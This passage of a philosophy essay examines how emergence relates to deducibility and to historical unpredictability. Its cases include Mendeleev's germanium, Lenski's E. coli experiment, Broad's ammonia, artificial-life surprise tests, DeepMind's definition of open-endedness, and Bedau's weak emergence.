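Because this definition does not refer to parts, it applies to things that have none. In the 1920s physicists had to revise their theories to account for the spin of the electron, which has no known parts. Later theories also cannot change whether something meets the definition. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance suddenly vanished. No theory of metals at the time implied this, and a satisfactory one appeared only in 1957. Superconductivity may stop being emergent on Hempel and Oppenheim's definition when the theory changes, but it will always be true that nobody could have predicted it from what physicists knew in 1910.

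Henle allows predictors to use only the simplest hypothesis that fits the earlier data. For any surprise, some hypothesis fits all the earlier data and also implies the surprise, so if predictors could use any hypothesis that fits, nothing would be unpredictable. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at one place inside, one, two, three, four and five points divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Someone who has only these counts will predict 32 regions for six points, but the right answer is 31. The formula (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24, where n is the number of points, fits all five earlier counts and also gives 31 for six points.

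Henle accepted that, on his view, Newton could in theory have anticipated the result of the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. He thought Newton's only obstacle was that the hypothesis he needed was not the simplest one for his data. The introduction to a modern reprint of *The status of emergence* calls this unsound, arguing that it makes no sense to suppose Newton could have done this. That objection concerns what Newton could have thought of, but Henle needs only the logical point that some hypothesis compatible with Newton's evidence implies the result.

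A more serious problem is that the meaning of "simple" is unclear. The formula for the regions looks more complicated than doubling, but someone who thinks about how the lines cross will find it natural. Hempel and Oppenheim objected that nobody had a satisfactory definition of simplicity. Henle concluded that emergence could be a feature of the world, and not just of our knowledge, only if simplicity were one too, and he doubted that it was. Bergmann (1944), in *Holism, Historicism, and Emergence*, thought Henle had been very successful in clarifying the idea of emergence. Henle did clarify it, but he made it depend on a standard for choosing between hypotheses.

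### Silver chloride and germanium

Some emergentists made the bolder claim that no theory based on the existing evidence could have predicted certain properties before somebody observed them. Broad, for instance, thought it "absolutely necessary" to study samples of silver chloride to know its chemical properties. Hempel and Oppenheim thought the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had refuted this view half a century earlier.

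Mendeleev had arranged the elements in rows by atomic weight, so that similar elements fell into the same column. His *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements* (1871) explains how to estimate an element's properties from those of the elements on either side, above and below. His table had a gap under silicon. He called the missing element eka-silicon, from the Sanskrit for "one", and gave it an atomic weight of about 72. This number comes roughly from averaging the weights of its four neighbours. Silicon, above the gap, has a weight of 28, and tin, below it, 118. Arsenic, on one side, has 75, and Mendeleev estimated 68 for the element on the other side, which was also missing. The average is 72.25.

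He did the same for other properties. Eka-silicon would be about 5.5 times as dense as water, chemists would easily extract it from its compounds with carbon or sodium, and its sulphide would not dissolve in water but would dissolve in ammonium sulphide. In 1886 Clemens Winkler isolated germanium from a silver ore. Germanium has an atomic weight of 72.6 and is 5.3 times as dense as water. *Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) reports that Mendeleev at first took it for a different missing element, eka-cadmium, and that two other chemists, Viktor von Richter and Lothar Meyer, identified it as eka-silicon.

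People can therefore know a good deal about a substance, including how its compounds will behave, before anyone has examined a sample. Broad went too far in calling such an examination "absolutely necessary", but he was mainly concerned with deducing a compound's properties from its elements. Mendeleev did not deduce germanium's properties from its constituents, since nobody in 1871 knew that atoms had any. He inferred them from a pattern among similar substances, which he could not explain. Relative to the chemistry of 1871, the properties of germanium were organisationally unpredictable, because no theory derived them from parts, yet Mendeleev foresaw them. The example refutes the claim that nobody can foresee such properties, but it does not affect Broad's claim about deduction.

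Germanium also existed long before its discovery in 1886. Hempel and Oppenheim's other example, the atomic bomb, is closer to a true first instance. Physicists predicted from established theory that it would explode under specified conditions and release enormous energy, and the first test confirmed this in July 1945.

Inference from a pattern fails where the pattern itself changes. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, point out that Mendeleev's table of 1869 had a question mark for an element like silicon with an atomic weight of 70. It had no place for argon, which chemists discovered in 1894 and which belongs to a column that the table lacked. Mendeleev's other forecasts did less well than the famous ones, and Scerri's scorecard lists eight successes out of fifteen. Stewart counts five of the seven failures as one error, because they all come from continuing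 the pattern unchanged through the lanthanides, a run of very similar metals that do not fit it. The same method was excellent in one part of the table and useless in another, and Mendeleev could not tell in advance where it would fail.

### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

All these limits depended on what somebody happened to know. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that there is also a limit which no increase in knowledge could remove. His target was historicism, by which he meant the attempt to foretell the course of human history from its laws or rhythms. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the five steps of the argument that Popper gave in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

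1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history that does for societies what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicism fails in its main aim.

The argument depends on the second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the idea with a conversation in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He has now invented the wheel himself, so its invention is no longer in the future.

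McDonough traces the second step to Popper's indeterminism, his belief that the world resembles a cloud more than a clock. But Popper also claimed to have a proof that doesn't depend on indeterminism. He argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, even a perfectly deterministic one, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To predict a result, it would have to obtain that result, and would then have it before the predicted time.

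One objection to the second step is that we can predict that people will know something without knowing what they will know. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to have the sequence of human DNA within fifteen years. The project finished about two years early, but in 1990 the planners could not have written the sequence down. The second step therefore holds for the content of discoveries but not for many facts about them, such as when they will come and what questions they will answer. We can also predict someone else's discoveries, as a teacher does who knows what the class will find in the laboratory tomorrow. Popper answered by extending the argument to a whole society of predictors. That works for knowledge that nobody in the society has, but it does not rule out the teacher's prediction, because the teacher already knows the result.

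There is also a gap between the second and third steps. Knowledge may strongly influence history without influencing every part of it, and some trends may continue whatever people learn. McDonough's example of a failed forecast is Malthus's prediction of mass starvation, which did not allow for later improvements in farming. But a demographer can predict much more reliably how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in ten years, because all of them are already sixty. Popper allowed for such cases, and said his argument left room for some social predictions, in particular predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. An article on Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and made no unconditional forecasts, but sets it aside because Popper's argument does not depend on what Marx believed. McDonough also objects that the first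 step concerns human knowledge in general and the second only scientific knowledge, so the argument may not apply to a writer like Oswald Spengler, who claimed to grasp history by intuition, though this is no reason to trust his intuitions.

The argument still establishes a real but narrow limit on foresight. Nobody can foresee the full content of an idea before having it, or the features of events that depend on that content. This limit has no bearing on whether anyone could have foreseen a compound or a fish.

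### Can anyone list the possibilities in advance?

In *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012), the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil and the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman compare evolution with the motion of planets. An astronomer knows in advance what states a system of planets can be in, since each state is a set of positions and momenta. All these possible states make up the phase space, and the laws of motion determine the system's path through it from its present state. The three argue that biology has no such space, because the states that matter in evolution include what organs are *for*, and nobody can list in advance all the functions that organs may come to have.

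Kauffman's favourite case is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish hold its depth without effort. On the account he follows, it evolved from the lungs of early fish. The air in a lung affects buoyancy, and this side effect turned out to be useful and became a function. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside them. The swim bladder made that way of life possible without causing it, a relation Kauffman calls "enablement". He compares the functions of organs to the uses of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop a window or scratch a back. No rule generates the rest of the list. If the possibilities cannot be stated, nobody can write equations for movement among them or assign them probabilities, since both require a list of possible outcomes.

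Biologists can, however, state some spaces of possibilities in advance. In 1970 John Maynard Smith described the space of all possible proteins. Proteins are chains built from twenty kinds of amino acid, so there are exactly 20¹⁰⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and evolution moves among them one change at a time. The set of all DNA sequences of a given length can be defined in the same way. Longo and his colleagues can answer that nobody could learn from such a list which sequences make a swim bladder, or what use a swim bladder would be, just as nobody could learn the plots of future novels from a list of every possible string of letters, although the list would contain them all. That is correct, but it turns their claim into one about vocabulary, namely that the possibilities can be stated as sequences but not as functions. Alexander's Laplacean calculator might compute every future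 movement of the molecules in a fish without having the concept of a swim bladder, so it no longer follows that no law entails what happens.

Even if nobody can list every new function in advance, someone may still foresee a particular one. In 1945 Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin would breed bacteria that could resist it, and this later happened.

### Twelve populations and one that changed

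In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain and grew them in separate flasks of the same broth. The broth contained a little glucose, which the bacteria could eat, and a lot of citrate, which they could not. *E. coli* can digest citrate, but when oxygen is present it does not make the protein that would bring citrate into the cell. Microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. Every day Lenski's group moved one hundredth of each population to fresh broth, where it multiplied for six to seven generations until the glucose ran out. Every 500 generations they froze a sample that they could later thaw and regrow.

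For more than 30,000 generations no population used the citrate. Then, by generation 31,500, cells that could use it appeared in one of the twelve populations, and within about 2,000 more generations their descendants had turned the flask visibly cloudy. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations. The change might have needed an extremely rare mutation that was equally unlikely at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that could occur, or have its effect, only in cells that already carried certain earlier ones. To test these explanations, the researchers thawed cells from many points in that population's history and let them evolve again. Late cells should be more likely than early ones to evolve citrate use if earlier mutations were needed, and equally likely if the change needed only one rare mutation.

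They ran three sets of replays. Citrate users appeared in 4 of 72 cultures in the first, 5 of 340 in the second and 8 of 2,800 in the third. All seventeen came from cells of generation 20,000 or later. The trend toward later generations was weak in the largest set alone but clear in the three together. They also tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users. They concluded that a mutation present by generation 20,000 had made the ability more likely to evolve. In 2012 they identified the later step that produced the ability. The cell had copied a stretch of its DNA, which put the gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that works in the presence of oxygen.

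Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich challenged the interpretation in 2016. They grew *E. coli* in media where citrate was almost the only food and left the cultures for much longer before transferring them. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations, with genetic changes of the same class as those in Lenski's flask. They concluded that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's conditions and did not show that the change was a unique event. In his experiment, the bacteria were without glucose for only part of each day, so a mutant that could barely live on citrate had little time to benefit from it before the next transfer.

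Blount and Lenski replied that their claim concerned only the long experiment, whose conditions were the same for all twelve populations, and that they had never called the change nearly impossible for *E. coli* under all conditions. By then the populations had passed 60,000 generations, and only one used citrate. The reply holds for those conditions. The 46 mutants show that the ancestor did not need 20,000 generations of preparation when selection was strong and continuous, but they do not explain why late cells produced citrate users and early cells did not in the same broth and on the same schedule.

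In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), an essay on the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that evolution would turn out differently if it could be run again, the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two senses of contingency. An outcome may be contingent in the sense that the same starting point can lead to different results. It may also be contingent *upon* an earlier event, meaning that it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without that event. Lenski's experiment shows the first kind, because twelve populations with one ancestor evolved differently, and most replays from late cells failed even when others from the same stock succeeded. It also shows the second, because the difference between early and late cells indicates that the outcome depended on what had happened to the population by generation 20,000.

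Neither result shows that the event was unforeseeable in principle. Cells from the same stock are not in exactly the same physical state, and nobody could track every molecule in a flask. In 1988, biologists could have said that *E. coli* might evolve to grow on citrate, because the broth contained it and Barry Hall had reported in 1982 a laboratory mutant that grew on it. They had no way to predict whether this would happen in any of the flasks, or in which one, or when.

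Dependence on an earlier event can even make prediction easier. Before the replays, an experimenter who wanted citrate use to evolve again under the same conditions would not have known which frozen sample to thaw. Afterwards, a late sample was clearly the better choice, although the experimenter would still have needed many flasks.

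## Whether either kind of unpredictability defines emergence

The two kinds of unpredictability do not always occur together, so it matters which one defines emergence. The growth on citrate in Lenski's flask is emergent if the word means that nobody could have foreseen a property's first appearance, but not if it means that nobody can deduce the property from the parts and their arrangement. Biologists can now explain the growth from the parts of the cell.

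### Nagel's two cases

Nagel used his examples of weight and ammonia to show that neither of his doctrines of emergence entails the other. Nobody can deduce weight from geometry, but as far as anyone knows, weight is no newer than shape. Ammonia dissolving in water was new the first time it happened, but it may have been deducible from a theory of atoms.

Nagel adds that whether a statement follows from a theory is largely a question of logic, while whether a property is new is a question of history. To be certain that something had never happened before, we would have to know everything that had happened. Sometimes the evidence is good enough without that knowledge. If living things need moderate temperatures and the Earth was once far too hot for them, then life on Earth had a beginning. Nagel thought physicists had no comparable evidence about whether the processes now occurring inside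 atoms had always occurred.

Both cases concern temporal novelty, which differs from historical unpredictability because people can foresee something new. To separate deducibility from foresight, we need cases in which somebody could have attempted a forecast. Superconductivity was unforeseeable in 1910 but has been deducible since 1957. Mendeleev, by contrast, foresaw germanium's density without being able to deduce it.

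The two kinds of unpredictability can occur separately even when the theory stays the same. The superconductivity example doesn't show this, because the theory used in the deduction is 47 years younger than the evidence used in the forecast. But someone who has a theory and a description of an arrangement, and can finish the calculation in time, can deduce only what will happen if the parts come to be arranged that way. The deduction doesn't tell them whether the parts ever will be. In 1988 a biologist could have worked out that an *E. coli* cell with a citrate transporter that worked in oxygen would probably grow on citrate, but no biologist could have worked out whether a cell in one of the flasks would ever acquire such a transporter.

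### What one sample changes

People often use earlier cases to forecast things they cannot deduce, but a first instance has no earlier cases of the same kind. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad gives the name "trans-ordinal laws" to laws that connect wholes with properties nobody can deduce from lower-level laws. Their only peculiarity, he says, is that we cannot discover such a law until we meet an actual instance of the whole. After that we can use it like any other law, to suggest experiments, make predictions and control things.

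Before anyone has smelled ammonia, not even Broad's archangel knows what it smells like. After smelling it once, people can predict that later samples will smell the same. But on Broad's view, they still cannot deduce the smell from the structure of the molecule, however many samples they smell.

The sample also has to reach the person making the prediction. Ammonia existed long before anything could smell it, and Broad allows that the archangel could learn about the smell from someone else. The prediction depends on the predictor's evidence, so a student who has never come across ammonia or heard about it is in the same position as the first person who smelled it.

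In 1739 David Hume suggested that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could form an idea of the missing shade from its neighbours. Broad denied that anyone could form the concept of a new shade in this way. If Hume was right, some colours can be foreseen much as germanium was, by filling a gap in a series. The missing shade would still not be deducible in Broad's sense, because it would be inferred from other colours rather than from vibrations.

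This asymmetry is a problem for anyone who defines emergence by historical unpredictability. If a property is emergent only while nobody can foresee it, the smell of the first bottle is emergent but the smell of an identical second bottle is not. Lloyd Morgan and Alexander thought that life was emergent in general, not just on the day it began. They could reply that a property is permanently emergent if its first instance was unforeseeable.

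That resolves the case of the second bottle, but life and mind, their main examples, first appeared when there was nobody to foresee anything. *Everything* was then unforeseeable from the evidence anyone had, including the weights of compounds. So the definition has to refer to an imaginary observer, and both men imagined one. We must then say what this observer knows. If it has seen only simpler things and has no theory, it will fail to foresee almost anything new. If it knows all the true laws and the complete state of the world, it will fail to foresee only what happens by chance and what cannot be deduced. In the second case, apart from chance, historical unpredictability is no longer a criterion separate from non-deducibility.

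### Four combinations

The table below gives a case for each combination, with the theory or date that determines its place.

| | Someone could have foreseen the first appearance | Nobody could have foreseen the first appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Deducible from the parts and their arrangement | The weight of carbon bisulphide, which follows from the atomic weights by addition and was predictable before any had formed | Superconductivity, which follows from the theory of 1957 but was unforeseeable in 1910 |
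| Not deducible | The density of germanium, which did not follow from the chemistry of 1871 but which Mendeleev foresaw in that year | The smell of ammonia before anyone had smelled it, if Broad is right that it follows from no theory of its parts |

Weight in general doesn't belong in the table because, as far as anyone knows, there was never a first instance of it. A second bottle of ammonia, considered separately, would go at the bottom left. A new theory can move a case from the bottom row to the top. For example, physicists can now calculate the density of germanium from its nuclei and electrons. A discovery can move a case between columns only by correcting a mistake about what people could have known at the time.

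Broad, Hempel and Oppenheim count the bottom row as emergent. Henle counts the right column, provided the form is new. Lloyd Morgan and Alexander seem to have had the bottom-right cell in mind, since they used each kind of unpredictability to support the other.

The bottom row and the right-hand column both include more than most emergentists wanted. The bottom row includes the temperature of a clock, if the theory is mechanics, and the right-hand column includes the spin of the electron, although an electron has no parts. In *Explaining Emergence*, Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (1997) point out that a "new property" can be anything from being one unique object to being alive, and that if every new property counts, emergence covers the creation of anything. They connect emergence with the passage between levels, and recognise four main levels: physical, biological, psychological and social.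 This would rule out trivial novelties such as Nagel's square standing on its corner, but it requires a definition of "level" that does not already rely on emergence. Broad's definition does rely on it, because it ranks one order of things above another partly for having properties that nobody can deduce from the lower one.

### Surprise

Scientists sometimes call a system's behaviour emergent simply because it surprised them. In the 1990s this was common in artificial life, a field in which researchers build programs and robots that behave in some ways like living things. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, worried that careless use of the word would discredit serious work on emergence. They proposed a test, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, with three conditions:

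1. Design: someone has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L₁.
2. Observation: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a language L₂.
3. Surprise: L₁ and L₂ are different, and it is not obvious to the observer how the interactions cause the behaviour, so the observer is surprised.

Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares, passes. On a black square, it paints the square white and turns left, and on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. After thousands of moves it begins to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. A simulated wasp colony also passes. Each wasp places its next brick according to the bricks around it, and together the wasps build nests that look strikingly like real ones.

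A wall-following robot with one program for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls fails the test. Luc Steels had called its behaviour emergent because neither program refers to keeping a constant distance from the wall, which is Nagel's point about missing terms. Ronald and colleagues agree that the programs and the behaviour are described in different languages, but they think anyone who knows the two programs can readily deduce what the robot will do.

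Their remaining case shows a weakness in the test. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated birds that follow three rules: avoid crowding their neighbours, steer towards the neighbours' average heading, and steer towards their average position. When the flock meets an obstacle, it parts and then joins up again on the other side. Ronald and colleagues say that this was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but may no longer be one, because wide use in computer graphics has removed the surprise. But someone who has watched a hundred simulated flocks will expect the next one to part around a pillar, and may still have no idea how the three rules make it do so. Ronald and colleagues say that what matters is how hard it is to get from L₁ to L₂, so a loss of surprise would be relevant only if it came from working out how the rules produce the behaviour. Their verdict on the flock seems to rest on familiarity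 with the behaviour instead.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, describe a case where only one of these has happened. They imagine an engineer who uses a process modelled on natural selection to produce a rubbish-collecting robot. In tests the robot picks up 72% of the rubbish, so the engineer knows roughly what it will do. But he cannot explain its performance from its sensors, motors and control program, and it amazes him every time he thinks hard about it. They call this "unsurprising surprise". They also count neural networks that recognise handwriting as emergent, because the observer cannot fully explain how they classify new characters, or predict the result without exact computation. The engineer is in much the same position as Broad's chemist with a second bottle of ammonia, except that the robot's behaviour does follow from its parts and the engineer just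 can't do the derivation.

Surprise is not a reliable sign of historical unpredictability either. Nobody can foresee how a fair die will land, but none of the six numbers surprises anyone. An eclipse is predictable, but it may astonish a person who has no almanac. Once you have seen a result, it is also hard to know whether you would have expected it. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers might write down their expectations before diagnosing emergence. This would suit Peter Cariani's view of emergence as a deviation of a system's behaviour from an observer's model of it.

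David Chalmers also uses expectation, but only to define weak emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, he calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are merely unexpected given the principles that govern some lower-level domain, and he contrasts this with strong emergence. (Mark Bedau uses "weak emergence" differently, for behaviour that people can derive only by simulation.) Chalmers thought strong and weak emergence were easy to confuse, and noted that the papers for a workshop in Granada were about evenly divided between them.

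Chalmers's weak emergence needs a reasoner of limited ability, because someone who saw every consequence of the low-level principles would expect everything that follows from them. What counts as emergent therefore depends on how limited the reasoner is. A person with a pencil and an hour would probably expect the robot to follow walls, but would probably not expect the ant's highway.

### Novelty relative to a model

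*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) measures an observer's failure to predict without mentioning amazement. The paper uses this measure to define open-endedness, roughly the ability of a system such as biological evolution or human technology to keep producing new and interesting things. It does not define emergence, but its definition of open-endedness contains an exact account of novelty.

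In their set-up, a system produces a sequence of things, which they call artifacts. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t uses a statistical model to predict the one that will appear at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad this prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is novel for the observer if, for every t and every T > t, there is a still later time T′ such that

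E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, if the observer stopped learning at any point, there would always be artifacts further ahead that they would predict worse. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. Learnable means that seeing more of the history always improves the observer's prediction.

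A television that shows only random noise is not novel in this sense. Nobody can predict the specks in the next frame, but a fixed model's average error is the same for every frame, so later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to channels with arbitrary and unrelated patterns, the observer may keep meeting something new, but the old channels do not help to predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable. These examples are reasons not to use historical unpredictability alone as the criterion of emergence. The exact pattern of specks on a noisy screen has almost certainly never occurred before, and nobody could have foreseen it, but it is not what anyone means by an emergent property.

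Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that keeps designing aircraft. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find the designs novel but cannot learn the principles behind them. Nor is it open-ended for an alien that already knows far more about aerospace, because the alien can understand the designs but finds nothing new in them.

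Their main real example is AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. Its successive versions in training won with moves that experts thought unlikely. Human players did better against it by studying its play, but it kept finding ways to beat them. Other systems stop being novel after a while. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, began to level off after about a month of training.

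Like Henle's definition of emergence, this one does not refer to parts, so it belongs on the historical side. It replaces Henle's "simplest hypothesis" with the observer's model, which avoids having to define simplicity. It also measures only prediction. For example, an observer's error about the smell of ammonia falls sharply after one sniff, whether or not anyone can ever derive the smell from the molecule.

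### Unpredictable from what?

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments*, argued that an event is predictable or unpredictable only relative to some body of information. Miller had used "emergent" interchangeably with "unpredictable" and applied both words to events without qualification. They compared calling an event simply "unpredictable" to calling a straight line "parallel" without saying to what. For example, someone who knows the laws of celestial mechanics and a few principles of optics can predict a lunar eclipse only if they also know the positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon at some time. If Hempel and Oppenheim are right, it may not be a defect that the answer depends on who is observing.

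The comparison suggests that relativity is not a problem in itself. Once we name the second line, whether the first is parallel to it is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, anyone can check whether the eclipse follows from a given set of data and laws. The student and the alien do not disagree about the aircraft, just as two people do not disagree if one says that a street is parallel to the river and the other says that it is not parallel to the railway.

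Dependence on the observer's information becomes a defect when nobody states that information, or when observers can adjust the standard to suit the result. Hughes and colleagues guard against this by requiring the observer to fix the measure of error before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away what the system produced, make up new artifacts and find those novel and learnable. The surprise test has no comparable safeguard unless researchers record their expectations, and even then others may struggle to check what the observer knew.

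Hempel and Oppenheim went further by calling the unqualified phrase meaningless. But Broad can qualify it by adding "from any body of information that includes no sample or report of the smell". The completed phrase is as meaningful as saying that a line is parallel to none of the sides of a triangle.

### Sartenaer: explanation on both sides

Some philosophers think unpredictability is the wrong criterion for emergence. Sartenaer (2015), in *Synchronic Vs. Diachronic Emergence*, bases his account on whether something can be explained, and contrasts it with accounts based on unpredictability. He concludes that emergence is "two-faceted", in that it always has a synchronic side, which concerns a whole and its parts at one time, and a diachronic side, which concerns the whole and what came before it.

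Being able to predict a property is different from being able to explain it. Mendeleev predicted the density of germanium but could not explain it, so judged by the science of 1871, it could be emergent on Sartenaer's account even though it was foreseeable. Superconductivity has had an explanation since 1957, so the failure to predict it in 1910 would not make it emergent today. Sartenaer's account therefore follows the rows of the table more closely than the columns, although it has a historical side.

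If we can't explain a property synchronically, from a whole's atoms and their arrangement, we should expect to be unable to explain it diachronically either. A diachronic explanation would have to follow the separate atoms as they came together and then get from their arrangement to the property, and we have assumed that this last step is impossible. It is less clear that a diachronic failure brings a synchronic one. In Lenski's flask, chance made the history unforeseeable, but the parts of the cell explain the resulting growth on citrate well. Someone who agrees with Sartenaer could answer that biologists have also explained how the ability arose, mutation by mutation, and that only its timing remains unexplained.

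Sartenaer's later work puts more weight on the diachronic side. Guay and Sartenaer (2016), in *A New Look at Emergence. Or when After is Different*, propose "transformational emergence" and support it with the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a very thin, very cold layer enter new collective states as a magnetic field changes. Here one can compare the electrons before and after the change, rather than a whole with its parts. Sartenaer's *Flat Emergence* generalises this idea and argues that it makes sense of cases that synchronic or hierarchical accounts cannot accommodate. If such cases exist, emergence probably doesn't always have a synchronic side, unless these cases have one that the usual accounts miss.

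### Butterfield: novel behaviour that follows from the parts

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield argues that a property can remain emergent after someone deduces it. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (Butterfield, 2011) calls behaviour emergent when it is novel and robust relative to a comparison class, often the system's parts. Behaviour is novel if we cannot define it in terms of that class, or if it has features that the class lacks. It is robust if it stays the same when we vary the class or our assumptions about it. Butterfield uses "reduction" much as Nagel did, to mean deducing one theory from another with the help of suitable definitions, and argues that emergence can occur with or without it.

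He recognises that a valid deduction adds no content to its premises, which makes it hard to see how anyone could deduce something novel. He answers that we can take a limit first and then make the deduction. A simple example is xᴺ, where x ranges from 0 to 1. For any finite N, the graph is an unbroken curve. As N grows without limit, xᴺ shrinks to 0 for every x below 1 but stays at 1 when x = 1, so we can prove that the limiting graph has a jump even though none of the curves does. Physicists treat boiling in a similar way. For a finite number of molecules, their equations give a density that changes smoothly with temperature, and a true jump appears only when the number of molecules goes to infinity.

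A kettle contains a finite number of molecules, so the density of its contents changes continuously, though too steeply for anyone to distinguish the change from a jump. Even when N is only 1,000, xᴺ rises from about 0.00004 at x = 0.99 to 1 at x = 1. If we apply Butterfield's idea to real kettles, novelty therefore becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how steep a change must be to count. He admits that what counts as "striking" is likely to be subjective, and that people may disagree about the right comparison class. He also doubts that "emergence" has a single best meaning, and is happy to accept other meanings, including Bedau's.

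On Butterfield's definition, superconductivity is a good candidate for emergence although physicists can derive it, because a single electron cannot be a superconductor and many different metals can. The weight of carbon bisulphide is not a good candidate, because its atoms have weight too. Both are in the top row of the table, so deducibility does not determine which is emergent, and foresight plays no part in the definition. His definition is probably closer to what physicists mean by "emergent" than either kind of unpredictability is. But it would also allow the smell of ammonia to be emergent, for quite different reasons if Broad is right. Someone who wants to know whether there are trans-ordinal laws would still have to ask which of these things can be deduced.

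## Behaviour that can be predicted only by running the system

Behaviour can follow completely from a system's parts and still be very hard to derive. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed weak emergence to capture what scientists who study complex systems usually mean by "emergent". The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram proposed the related idea of computational irreducibility to explain why such systems are hard to predict. Both ideas concern behaviour that can be predicted only by working through each step of the system.

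### Bedau's weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) distinguishes a system's microstates, the states of its parts, from its macrostates, the properties of the whole that the microstates make up. The microdynamic is the rule that takes the system from one microstate to the next. Bedau calls a macrostate weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly. If the system is closed and deterministic, the only external condition is its starting state. Otherwise, they also include whatever enters from outside and every chance event.

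Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change state simultaneously at each step according to the states of their neighbours. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as the glider, a group of five living cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Anyone can calculate where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps. The R pentomino also has five living cells, but it grows irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps, what it leaves behind settles into a stable pattern that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

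The definition does not depend on how much anyone knows. Bedau says even Laplace's calculator would have to run the R pentomino, though it could do so much faster than we can. A simulation is a derivation, so weakly emergent properties are deducible from the parts. Broad would therefore not have called them emergent. Bedau accepts this, and he finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that scientists need it.

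Bedau admits that he has no proof that one must simulate the R pentomino to learn its fate, and that there may be none. He thinks the claim has good empirical support, but mostly because people have looked for shortcuts and not found any. In practice, then, "weakly emergent" tends to mean "without a known shortcut".

The definition also has to distinguish deriving an answer from having it. A program that just prints "1,103" immediately gives the right answer for the R pentomino, but it is not a counterexample because it does not derive the number from the rule of Life. The program can still be used to forecast the next run. As with ammonia, one observation of the R pentomino is enough to predict every later case with the same starting pattern.

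### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld explain Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if finding its state after t steps requires running it for t steps or doing an equivalent amount of computation, so the work of prediction grows as one looks further ahead. Storing answers in advance does not avoid this work, because t has no upper limit and no finite list covers every case. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the definition somewhat loose, since it is not always clear how to compare the work done by different kinds of computer.

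Weak emergence is a feature of a particular macrostate of a system, while irreducibility is a feature of the system's evolution in general, so an irreducible system can have macrostates that are not weakly emergent. The Game of Life is probably irreducible in general, but an empty grid always stays empty, so its emptiness a million steps from now is not weakly emergent. Irreducibility also concerns the complete state of the system, and some large-scale facts may be easy to predict even when the complete state is not. Wolfram went further than Bedau by conjecturing, on the basis of numerical experiments, that most automata with complex-looking behaviour are irreducible and that such systems are common in nature.

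### Rule 90 has a shortcut

The simplest automata that Wolfram studied consist of a single row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight possible combinations of three colours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by writing 1 for black and 0 for white and reading the eight results as a binary number.

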